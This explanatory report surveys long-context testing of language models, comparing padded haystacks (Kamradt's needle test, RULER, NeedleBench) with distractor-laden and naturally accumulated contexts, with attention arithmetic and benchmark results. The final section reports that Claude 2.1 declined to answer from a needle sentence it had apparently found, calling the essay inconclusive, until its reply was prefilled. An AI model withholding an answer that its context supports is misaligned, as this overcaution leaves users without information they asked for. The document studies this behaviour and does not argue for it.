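# Padded and Naturally Built Long Contexts in Language Model Testing

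## Long-context tests and the text they place around a task

A language model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next output, such as a user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and the results of commands it has run. Developers measure context in tokens, the word pieces that software splits text into before a model processes it. The University of New Mexico puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the model's own response in that number.

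Context windows have grown quickly. In late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo raised the limit in ChatGPT from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, or about 300 book pages, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of a million.

A model with a large context window may still use long inputs poorly, and Anthropic itself warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. Measuring how well a model uses long inputs requires ones with known answers, which are hard to get. Somebody has to read the long document, write questions about it and check the answers, and the model may have seen the document in training anyway. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, give both problems as reasons for the appeal of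 artificial tests. Testers therefore often take a short task with a known answer and surround it with filler, text that the task does not need, until the input reaches the length they want.

In ordinary use, contexts get long without padding because people load related documents, conversations go on, and models work through tasks step by step. To find out whether results from padded contexts hold in these naturally built ones, we first need to look at what testers put around the task.

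### The original needle test

The best-known design is Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester inserts a short fact (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for it, then repeats this with the needle at other depths and the haystack at other lengths. Kamradt's haystack was made up of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. His needle was a sentence to the effect that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

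In a trial at 100,000 tokens with the needle a quarter of the way down, a script joins Graham's essays end to end and trims them to 100,000 tokens, less a reserve of 200 for instructions and the answer. It then inserts the needle, the San Francisco sentence, between two sentences about 25,000 tokens in. The model receives the whole text with a question at the end. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a replication on OpenAI's developer forum, asked "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" and told the model to use only the context. A second call to a model then grades the answer against the needle. Kamradt's grading scale, which Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* reproduces, runs from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 10 (completely accurate). Each trial gives one score, which fills one cell in a grid of context lengths and needle depths.

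Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show results for GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 found the sentence at every length when it was at the very top. The Decoder reported at the time that above roughly 73,000 tokens, GPT-4 began to miss sentences placed between 7 and 50 percent of the way down. The trial just described falls in this weak region. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as length increased.

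These grids are less reliable than they look. Kamradt ran each GPT-4 cell once, or twice at the larger sizes. According to Inspect Evals, a model-testing library hosted by the UK government, Anthropic later showed that a small change to the prompt drastically improved Claude 2.1's results. The grading model can also make mistakes. In a run of the library's own version of the test, the needle was about the first band to play on the Moon, and the grading model marked some correct answers as wrong because no band has ever played there.

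The task is also easy. The question and the needle share the words "thing to do in San Francisco", which probably appear nowhere else in the haystack. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes the test as direct lexical matching, which means finding the same words again. By 2025 leading models scored close to perfect on it, so it no longer distinguished between them.

### RULER and NeedleBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to make this kind of test harder while keeping it convenient. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) generated 13 tasks by script and ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

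Eight of the tasks are needle tests. The needle is usually a "special magic number" attached to a word, and the prompt announces beforehand that a quiz will follow. Some versions ask for several needles at once. Others add distractors, text that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question, here magic numbers attached to other words. In the most extreme version the haystack consists of nothing else. The remaining five tasks go beyond lookup:

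- Variable tracking scatters a chain of assignments through the filler (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, and so on), and the model has to name every variable that ends up with the value.
- Two word-counting tasks give the model a long list and ask for the most frequent words.
- Two question-answering tasks hide the paragraph that holds the answer among other paragraphs from the same dataset.

Nearly every model passed the plain needle test but scored lower on the full RULER set as inputs grew. GPT-4 fell from 96.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 81.2 percent at 128,000. Hsieh and colleagues defined a model's "effective" context length as the longest input at which it still scores above 85.6 percent, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. That threshold is a convention. They acknowledged a larger limitation, which is that they could not check whether RULER scores reflected performance on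 real work because they lacked realistic tasks that were easy to grade. They advised against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *NeedleBench*, objected to the filler itself. Too much irrelevant text, they argued, lets a model succeed by focusing on a few key points without processing the rest. A lawyer's case file is different, because a small detail anywhere in it can change the outcome. They kept some padded tasks, with invented needles about places like "Emerald Island" planted in Graham's essays, and added one with no filler at all. Their Ancestral Trace Challenge gives the model between 2 and 512 shuffled statements of kinship and asks, for instance, for someone's eldest traceable ancestor. The summary measure, ENL-50, is the largest number N of statements at which the model still answers at least half the questions correctly:

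ENL-50 = max { N : P(N) ≥ 50% }, where P(N) is accuracy with N statements.

This removes the filler, but doubling N doubles the text and also lengthens the reasoning. A low ENL-50 therefore does not show whether the model failed because of the length of the text or of the reasoning.

### Kinds of surrounding text

The text around a task can be anything from noise to the record of a model's own work. Each of the invented examples below could surround the same question, "Where does the nightly backup go?", and the answer is always server K4.

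Random tokens have no grammar and no subject. RULER's word lists come close.

> olate 83 ving tuple Mar sne of (
> quar ish 7 lantern est bou the //

Repeated sentences have grammar, but after the first few lines they add nothing new. RULER uses a handful of them for its simplest haystack.

> The grass is green. The sky is blue.
> The grass is green. The sky is blue.

Unrelated prose is real writing on a different topic from the task, such as Graham's essays in Kamradt's test. It is neutral filler when it neither resembles nor contradicts the information needed for the task.

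> Most people who start a garden plant too much in the first spring.
> By July the beans have climbed over everything else.

Related prose is on the same subject as the question and contains distractors. Yang and colleagues, for example, hide one fictional biography among many others of the same form.

> A careful team keeps one copy of its data in another building.
> The weekly archive goes to server K2, which has slower disks.

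Whole natural documents come as their authors wrote them, and the evidence often lies dispersed over distant parts.

> Section 4 moves the nightly backup off K2, for the reasons in Section 2.
> Appendix C lists the new server for each job.

An accumulated history consists of a model's own earlier outputs and of the replies, documents and tool results they brought in.

K2 is 97 percent full, which explains why last night's backup failed. I moved the job to K4 and started a trial run. The next step is to check the log.

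Testers also combine natural documents with artificial tasks. LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* used all of Uber's annual report for 2021, about 290,000 tokens, but its task was still a recall test like Kamradt's.

### What changes along the way

A tester who moves from random tokens to accumulated history changes at least seven things at once.

| What differs | Needle in random tokens | Accumulated history |
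|---|---|---|
| Length | The tester chooses it | It depends on how the work goes |
| Share of the context taken by the evidence | One sentence, about 0.025 percent of 100,000 tokens | Often many passages, with no sharp edge between evidence and the rest |
| Distractors | None, except by chance | Old plans, failed attempts, outdated values |
| Coherence | None | Later steps follow from earlier ones |
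| Fit of the needle | It is the only sentence in sight | The fact arrives with the step that produced it |
| Need for inference | Repeat the sentence | Combine distant facts and work out which still hold |
| Who wrote it | A script | The model itself, with users and tools |

If a model does well at one end and badly at the other, the two scores cannot show which row of the table explains the difference. The middle kinds help only somewhat, because going from repeated sentences to essays adds not just coherence but also varied vocabulary and the chance that some passage resembles the question. Identifying the cause takes experiments that hold the task fixed and change one row at a time.

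People usually mean the last column when they say that a context built up organically. The phrase needs a stricter definition to be useful. A context has built up organically if each part is there because earlier parts led to it. A rough check is to ask whether deleting one part would have changed what came after it. Removing an essay from Kamradt's haystack leaves the next essay unchanged. But without the discovery of the full disk, the model in the server history would have had no reason to move to K4. It would probably have done something else, and everything after that would differ too. A padded history, which a tester has lengthened by inserting text that did not arise from the task, fails the check at every insertion.

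The later sections of a natural document depend on its earlier ones, but the author created that dependence without the model. In an agent's session, the model's own outputs help determine what comes later. Anthropic explains that each response becomes part of the input to later turns, along with any tool results. Some of the model's influence can predate the session. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, includes an example in which the model starts with 4,200 tokens of standing instructions and 680 tokens of its own notes from earlier sessions, including mistakes to avoid.

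An accumulated history is an incomplete transcript. Anthropic's software drops some of the model's earlier reasoning between turns, and its compaction feature replaces older conversation with summaries when the context window fills up. A tester who wants to copy such a history faithfully has to reproduce these omissions and summaries.

### What a test can predict

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts behavior in the situation the test is meant to represent. For long contexts, it covers three separate things, and a test can predict one well but be useless for another.

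A padded test can rank models correctly and still underestimate how often they fail. Suppose three models miss 1, 2 and 3 percent of the facts in a padded test, and 10, 20 and 30 percent in long working sessions. The order is the same in both, and the correlation between the two sets of figures is exactly 1, so the padded test is enough for someone choosing among the three. But each model's failure rate is ten times higher in the working sessions, and even a perfect correlation does not rule out a difference of that size.

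Longer contexts can also change how a model fails. In RULER's task of finding the most common words, more than 80 percent of Yi-34B's output at 128,000 tokens was a string copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. Hsieh and colleagues never saw it do this on short inputs. Copying and miscounting lower an accuracy score in the same way, but they are quite different problems for someone deciding where to use the model.

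Safety testing needs the second and third of these more than the first. A company about to let a model act on its systems wants to know how often the model will do harm and what kind, and a ranking shows neither. Padded tests are easier to run, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the input for one 100,000-token trial costs 80 cents, and the input for a grid the size of Kamradt's for GPT-4 costs about $116. According to Anthropic, the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

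Testing that kind of use directly is laborious. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the model reprocesses the whole context at each step, a history of 100,000 tokens takes 100 steps and about 5 million tokens of input, fifty times as much as the padded trial. Discounts for text the system has already stored remove most of the extra expense, but the test still takes hours to run and someone still has to build a realistic environment. Two runs of the same task also soon diverge, so the tester can't easily vary one thing in the history while keeping the rest fixed.

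The refusal rate for harmful requests placed after 100,000 tokens of essays can support a deployment that will run for days only if none of the seven differences in the table changes how the model responds to the request. The error could go in either direction, since a large amount of text from other sources may disrupt the responses of a model that would have done well after a long history of its own.

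## Length, neutral filler and competing text

When a context grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, the content of the added tokens may matter more than their number. Researchers can separate the two effects by fixing the length and changing only the text around the evidence. In the earlier example, the question is "Where does the nightly backup go?" and the answer is K4. The paragraph about beans is neutral filler, and "The weekly archive goes to K2" is a distractor. "The nightly backup goes to K2" is a rival statement, which is a distractor that gives a different answer to the question being asked.

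### Attention and the share left for the evidence

Nearly all current language models draw on earlier text through attention. A model has many attention heads, small units that each pull information from earlier tokens into the computation of the next one. A head first gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches the current position. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the evidence has the score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, the evidence receives the share

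a* = e^(s*) / ( e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j) ),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The larger this share, the more of the evidence reaches the rest of the model.

Because of the exponential, a few high scores can outweigh a huge number of low ones. In an invented example, the evidence is a single token with a score of 12, which adds e^12, or about 163,000, to the denominator. A filler token with a score of 0 adds only 1, while a near-copy of the evidence with a score of 11.5 adds about 99,000.

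| Text around the evidence | Added to the denominator | Share on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 filler tokens at score 0 | 32,000 | 0.84 |
| Four near-copies at score 11.5, no filler | 395,000 | 0.29 |
| Both | 427,000 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 filler tokens at score 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.14 |

Matching the effect of the four near-copies would take about 395,000 tokens of filler. Length still does harm in this formula, as the last row shows, and how much depends on how irrelevant the filler is. If the filler scored 3 instead of 0, each token would count twenty times as much.

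Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured such scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, looking only at the 1 to 2 percent of heads that do most to find relevant text. On average, the passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points higher than repeated filler sentences ("The grass is green" and so on), but only 2 to 3 points higher than passages that a search engine had returned for the question but that lacked the answer. The two margins differ by 5.83 on average, so a search-result token adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as a filler token. If search results make up a tenth of the surrounding text, they account for about 97 percent of its total weight.

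In a real model the scores also vary from one distractor to the next, and a longer context gives more of them a chance to score unusually high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, assuming that the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve. Suppose one distractor in a thousand scores high enough to spoil the answer. The chance that none of N distractors does is 0.999^N, which is 90 percent for a hundred distractors, 37 percent for a thousand and almost zero for ten thousand. To keep accuracy steady, the evidence's lead in score over the average distractor has to grow roughly in line with √(log N), so it must be about 40 percent larger with ten thousand distractors than with a hundred.

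N in this result counts only text with a real chance of scoring as high as the evidence, not the full length of the context, so neutral filler barely increases it. If the theory is right, a tester can add a lot of filler before a model has trouble finding a fact.

### Neutral filler in reasoning tasks

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that filler did a lot of harm. They took four kinds of short problem and split each one into evidence and a question:

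- Variable summation gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in mathematics.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- HumanEval asks for short pieces of code.

The evidence came first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In separate runs, the researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and the question exactly, to check whether they could still find the evidence. At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error, as many as it did without the essays, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent. Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 70.6 percent to 35.5 percent with about 26,000 tokens of essays. Overall, Du and colleagues reported losses of 13.9 to 85 percent.

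A model's ability to recite the evidence on request rules out the simplest explanation, that the evidence had become impossible to find, but it doesn't prove that the model used the evidence correctly in the separate run where it solved the problem. The researchers also had Mistral recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recited text alone, in a fresh context, which brought its accuracy at 26,000 tokens back up to 66.7 percent.

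Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces to test whether the essays or the length lowered performance. In one example, the problem sets x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. The model answered 146 when the problem was short. With 25,000 space tokens added, it correctly worked out that x2 is 100, but then concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it lacked the value of x2. Both open models lost at least 7 percent on every task at 30,000 spaces, and Llama lost 48 percent on variable summation. Even with the evidence moved next to the question, Llama lost up to 20 percent and Mistral up to 17 percent.

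Three closed models did better overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every variable summation problem even with 30,000 spaces, and GPT-4o lost only 1 point on MMLU. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but only 6 on GSM8K, and this gap looks more like a reaction to strange input than a general effect of length.

In their last variation, Du and colleagues masked the filler, setting the attention on every filler token to zero but still counting its position, so the question still came 30,000 positions after the evidence. The model could draw only on the evidence and the question, as in the short version. Llama lost 50 points on both variable summation and code, and the smallest loss at 30,000 tokens was Mistral's 7.9 points on code. The researchers concluded that a longer input hurts performance even when nothing in it distracts the model.

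Llama's results on the coding task fit this conclusion badly. The model lost 19.4 percent with 30,000 visible spaces and 50 points with the filler masked. If masking removes the last source of distraction and leaves only length, the loss should have been smaller with masking than with visible spaces.

### Neutral, masked and competing text in a lookup task

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested masking against visible text in a much simpler task. Each context contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu compared the probability of the right code in a short context with its probability in three long ones, which had the same length and had the evidence in the same place. The loss is

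Δ = log( p_short / p_long ),

measured in nats. A loss of one nat means that the probability has shrunk by a factor of e. The table gives the median losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, at 32,000 tokens. The figure for neutral text is for random numbers.

| Condition | Text around the evidence | Median loss | Probability left, compared with short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | (baseline) | 100% |
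| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 0.004 nats | 99.6% |
| Masked | The same filler, hidden from attention, with positions still counted | 1.20 nats | 30% |
| Competing | Statements of the same form as the evidence | 4.76 nats | 0.9% |

Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral filler and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing statements. Three other models, tested at up to 4,000 tokens, also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 0.91 at only 2,048 tokens.

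Liu's competing text mixes distractors, which give the code of something other than the river, with rival statements, which give a different number for the river. The script that generates the text picks each statement's subject at random from 51 nouns, so about one statement in 51 is a rival. A context of 32,000 tokens contains about 50 rivals on average.

Shorter contexts help separate the effects because many of them happen to contain no rival. The main part of the study consists of 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all at 512 to 2,048 tokens. The models' average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats in contexts without a rival and 1.38 to 3.24 nats in contexts with at least one, which is 9 to 110 times as much, depending on the model. In the abstract, Liu attributes this increase to a single rival, but the averages include contexts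 with several. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, exactly one rival raised the loss from 0.03 to 1.37 nats, about 46 times as much. The loss was 2.24 nats with two rivals and 3.45 with six or more.

In Liu's tests, distractors that shared only the format of the evidence had very little effect on loss. Liu inserted up to five, and their number explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation. Ghaffari and colleagues compared different kinds of distractors at a fixed length and found that same-format ones caused the largest drop in performance, so Liu's result may not hold for more than five. Liu couldn't check this in longer contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a rival.

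The study doesn't discuss the ambiguity that rival statements create. If a context gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, the question has no single right answer. A perfect reader could only split its probability evenly, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. With 50 rivals, that loss rises to about 3.9 nats. The measured losses are larger, at 1.37 and 4.76 nats, so the models did worse than an even split. But a large part of the loss that Liu attributes to competition comes from the ambiguity of the question, and no improvement in attention could remove it.

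### Attention as a predictor of failure

Liu also recorded the share of attention on the evidence in every trial, using the eight heads that attended most strongly to the evidence in the short context for each model and setting. The average share for these heads was between 0.51 and 0.77 in the short context and fell to between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing text.

Across the 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a*, where a* is the attention share, explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. The gap was similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens for the two models with the longest windows, where attention explained 32 and 33 percent and length explained 2 and 3 percent. When Liu added the number of competing items to the attention share as a predictor, the explained variance rose by at most 4 percentage points.

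Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely dropped until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. A model with such a threshold can look robust in a test with mild distractors and then fail when a few more are added.

Length varied only fourfold within each group of trials, which limits how much it could have explained and weakens the comparison with attention. The comparison is also weaker because attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variance in contexts without rivals, so most of its predictive power comes from the difference between contexts with and without rivals. Liu also notes that the study never changed the attention directly to see whether the loss would follow. All the main results come from one artificial lookup task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the study's numbers may not hold for larger models, although its formula applies to them too.

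### Why masking does not isolate length

Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points of accuracy at 32,000 tokens when the filler was masked, and none when the model could attend to the same filler. Liu's explanation is that masking creates a situation that never occurs in training. Models learn from continuous text, in which a token 30,000 positions back always has 30,000 attendable tokens after it, whereas masking leaves a gap in the positions. If Liu is right, the loss comes from this gap, which a context with an ordinary essay in the middle doesn't have.

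Liu repeated the MMLU experiment of Du and colleagues with two other models and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu compared masked text with visible filler, using 4,096 tokens of each. Accuracy was 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with visible neutral text, 53.9 percent with masked text and 36.0 percent with visible spaces. Masking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length, since it lowered accuracy more than the same amount of neutral text. Spaces are also a poor substitute for neutral text, presumably because thousands of them in a row are almost as rare in training as the gap that masking leaves.

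That removes two of the three pieces of evidence that length alone does harm. Liu's criticism doesn't apply to the third, the essays. They were visible, ordinary prose unrelated to the problems, which is the kind of control Liu recommends, and Mistral still lost half of its accuracy in mathematics when they were added. This supports a narrower claim, that neutral filler can badly hurt small models on tasks that take several steps, even when the same amount of it doesn't affect simple lookup.

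One possible reason is that errors add up. A model that retrieves a single fact correctly 97 percent of the time looks nearly perfect in a needle test. If a problem requires ten such facts and the errors are independent, the model retrieves all ten correctly only 74 percent of the time.

Neutral filler lowers scores less in more recent models. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used BABILong, a benchmark that scatters short reasoning problems about people, places and objects through old novels. The experiment cut contexts of up to 32,000 tokens to a quarter of their length by removing filler, while keeping every relevant sentence. If the filler had been lowering scores, they should have risen.

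| Model | Score with all the filler | Score at a quarter of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

The gains are statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus and GPT-5.5. A padded test at this length would therefore show irrelevant text hurting only the two weaker models. The stronger models' flat scores do not prove that they handle every context of 32,000 tokens well.

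Filler also doesn't need to be long to do harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes experiments with 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text placed before a question. The model's score for the right answer stopped falling at about 50 tokens, although the model copied more from longer passages. Moving the text to after the question made no clear difference to the score.

### Distractors at a fixed length

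Liu's competing statements come from a template, but in practice distractors usually come from search systems, which select passages because they resemble the question. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested how much this resemblance harms performance. They gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the search system's top results, filtered so that none contained the answer. In the other version, they replaced 15 of these 19 with real passages of the same length that the search system had ranked much lower.

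Phi-2, one of the two models, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5 percent of the questions when it received only the passage with the answer. Adding 19 top results lowered this to 24.5 percent. When weaker passages replaced all but four of those results, the score rose to 30.5 percent, recovering 6 of the 28 lost points. With longer passages, the other model's exact-answer score didn't recover. Resemblance may account for only a small part of the damage, or the four remaining top results may have been enough to cause most of it.

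Gao and colleagues kept contexts at a fixed length of up to 128,000 tokens and varied the share of the text that came from search results, filling the rest with repeated sentences or random Wikipedia passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that people had typed into Google, raising that share from zero to 10 percent caused 58 percent of the performance loss that a context full of search results would cause. If every distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10 percent. The attention formula predicts this pattern because the first strong distractors multiply a denominator that consists mostly of weak filler, and later ones add proportionally less.

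Other experiments by the same group fit the formula less well. In one series, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80 percent of them search results, and removed only search results. In another, they started with the same number of tokens, 20 percent of them search results, and removed only random passages. Accuracy improved equally in both series until about 47,000 tokens remained. But in the second series, the strongly competing text stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout. If competition were all that mattered, removing random passages should have improved accuracy very little.

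Random Wikipedia passages may draw more attention than the repeated sentences the researchers used when they measured their wide margin, or length may itself do harm once strong distractors are present. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, and Chroma's finding that distractors do more harm in longer contexts is compatible with both. Either way, Liu's practical advice to remove conflicting statements before worrying about length needs a qualification. When the context already contained many distractors, Gao and colleagues gained as much from shortening it as from selecting search results, until almost none were left.

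Larger models are also vulnerable. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, irrelevant chat histories and strong distractors to 11 datasets, and the scores of leading reasoning models fell by up to 80 percent. Using more computation when answering made the results worse.

### Haystacks built by search systems

The choice of search system also affects how hard a context is. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HaystackCraft, a benchmark built from all of English Wikipedia, with nearly 7 million articles and 97 million links between them. Four fifths of the benchmark's 500 questions require facts from two to four articles. Every context contains all the articles needed for the answer, and a search system fills the remaining space with the other articles it ranks highest for the question.

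The researchers compared several search methods. Sparse search (BM25) ranks articles by the words they share with the question. Dense search compares numerical representations of meaning. Hybrid search merges the two rankings. A graph-based method can then rerank the results of any of these, moving articles up if many links lead to them from the top results. The table shows F1 scores, which measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, at 128,000 tokens.

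| Model | Needed articles only | Sparse | Dense | Hybrid | Hybrid with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 70.1 |

All twelve models in the full comparison lost accuracy as the contexts grew. At the larger sizes, eleven of them scored lower with dense search than with sparse search. The drop from the first column to the others combines the effects of length and competing text, which can't be separated because HaystackCraft has no condition with 128,000 tokens of neutral filler. The last four columns have equal context lengths, and accuracy varies across them by 11 points for Llama and about 3 for o4-mini.

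The links raise Llama's score from 25.1 to 36.2, a 44 percent gain and the largest in the benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to better articles replacing misleading ones. But the link-based method also changes the order of the articles. In their tests with shuffled articles, the gain shrinks from 11 points to about 4, which suggests that order matters more in this case.

For some models, the order of the passages makes a large difference even when the text is identical. Gemma-3-27B scored 51.7 with the sparse search results in ranked order and 38.9 with the same articles shuffled. For o4-mini, the difference was less than half a point. A benchmark that shuffles its passages to avoid favoring any position can therefore considerably understate how well a model would do with a real search engine, which puts the best results first.

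In a second experiment, models searched in several rounds. After each round they summarized what they had found and rewrote the question, and the new wording determined the next set of articles. GPT-5's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.2 with one round to 63.3 with three, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 72.5 to 40.7. A single-round test would therefore have ranked the two models close together. GPT-5 mini's score also fell from 79.9 to 40.8 when there were no distracting articles, so most of its loss was unrelated to length. In some cases it had turned the question into a yes-or-no question and then answered "Yes", which is one way agents' own errors enter their later context.

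### Near-misses at very large scale

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, extended the same question to collections far larger than any context window. Their benchmark, EverMemBench-S (EMB-S), has 483 questions and a collection of 160,280 documents with 326 million tokens. For each question, a search model retrieved the documents most similar to the evidence, and a language model sorted them into three groups. If a document also supported the answer, the researchers counted it as evidence. They kept documents that looked similar but didn't support the answer, such as those about the wrong year, as near-misses. If a document contradicted the answer, they discarded the whole question.

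EMB-S therefore tests the effect of distractors and, as far as the checks worked, contains no rival statements. Its questions keep a single right answer, which avoids the ambiguity in Liu's task, but it also omits the kind of competing text that hurt performance most in that task.

The researchers first measured whether search systems could find the evidence as the collection grew from 64,000 tokens to 326 million. The best system placed an average of 93 percent of the needed documents among its first ten results in the smallest collections and 68 percent in the largest. For questions that needed several documents, it found all of them in 80 percent of cases in the smallest collections and 30 percent in the largest. Sparse search fell from 36 percent to 3 percent on the same measure.

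Then they gave whole collections to language models with large enough context windows, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.55 at 64,000 tokens, 3.45 at 256,000 and 3.28 at a million. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 3.45 to 3.01. These declines are modest for a sixteenfold increase in length, and much smaller than the collapse of small models in Liu's tests with competing text.

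Lin and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is telling similar documents apart, not length. Their design can't quite establish this, because the larger collections contain both more text and more similar documents. To separate the two effects, they would need to surround the same evidence with a million tokens of neutral text.

### What neutral padding can stand for

A lookup test in neutral filler checks whether a model can retrieve a fact from anywhere in its context window. A model that can't find a unique sentence among unrelated essays is unlikely to find it among similar text. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a model can handle distractors, even when the filler is made longer. With the scores in the invented example, a tester would need about 395,000 tokens of filler to match the effect of four near-copies.

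For tasks with several steps, neutral padding can also represent irrelevant text, such as a long report that a user pastes in with an unrelated problem. How much the padding hurts performance depends heavily on the model, as the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shows, so a result for one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

Retrieved documents and working histories need a different test. A tester who can run only a few conditions should keep the length fixed and replace a small share of the filler with related text, perhaps 1, 5 and 10 percent, because most of the performance loss in Gao's experiments occurred in that range.

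A working history can contain rival statements along with later text that explains why they no longer hold. In the backup server example, the early statement that the backup goes to K2 was true until the model moved the job to K4. Neutral filler contains no outdated values, so it probably makes a working history look easier than it is. Liu's random rivals include no explanation of which value is current, so they may make it look harder.

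## Coherent surroundings and facts that do not belong

Distractors hurt performance because they resemble the fact a model needs. The surrounding text can also make that fact look out of place. Kamradt's sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is unrelated to the essays around it, and in 2023 Anthropic blamed this mismatch for one of its models' poor results.

### Claude 2.1 and the out-of-place sentence

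In Kamradt's November 2023 test, Claude 2.1's recall fell sharply above about 90,000 tokens, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. Anthropic repeated the test and published an explanation, which Willison (2023), a software developer, linked to on December 6. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*, quotes the kind of reply the model gave, "the essay does not provide a definitive answer". Anthropic then started the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose from 27 to 98 percent.

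Language models write by continuing the text they have so far, so a reply that already begins with those words usually continues with a copied sentence and hardly ever with a refusal. Because nothing else in the test had changed, the model had probably found the sentence in most of the original failures but declined to use it. However, the added words also indicate what to look for, so they may have helped the model search as well.

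AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from a document that doesn't contain enough information to justify an answer. Anthropic believed this had made the model less willing to rely on a single sentence unrelated to the rest of the text. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* gives another of the company's examples, in which Claude 2.1 refused to recognize "National Needle Hunting Day" after a sentence declaring the holiday on November 21 was inserted into a legal text.

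Anthropic said that sentences native to a document didn't cause the same problem. But according to The Decoder, the added words also improved results for those sentences, so poor fit can't have been the only cause. Another cause, according to flyingpenguin, is a mismatch in wording. The needle gives the "best" thing to do in San Francisco, while the question asks for the "most fun" thing, and a careful reader might decline to answer for that reason alone. The added words can't separate these causes, because they push the model to answer in either case.

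Anthropic kept the added words when it tested its next models, and its *Claude 3 Model Card* explains that the words improve recall "by reducing refusals". The company also picked one of 30 needles at random for each prompt and added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5 percent on this version and Claude 3 Opus 99.4 percent. These scores show how well the models find a foreign sentence when the prompt encourages them to use it. Ordinary users don't add that encouragement, and the test didn't measure what the models would do without it.

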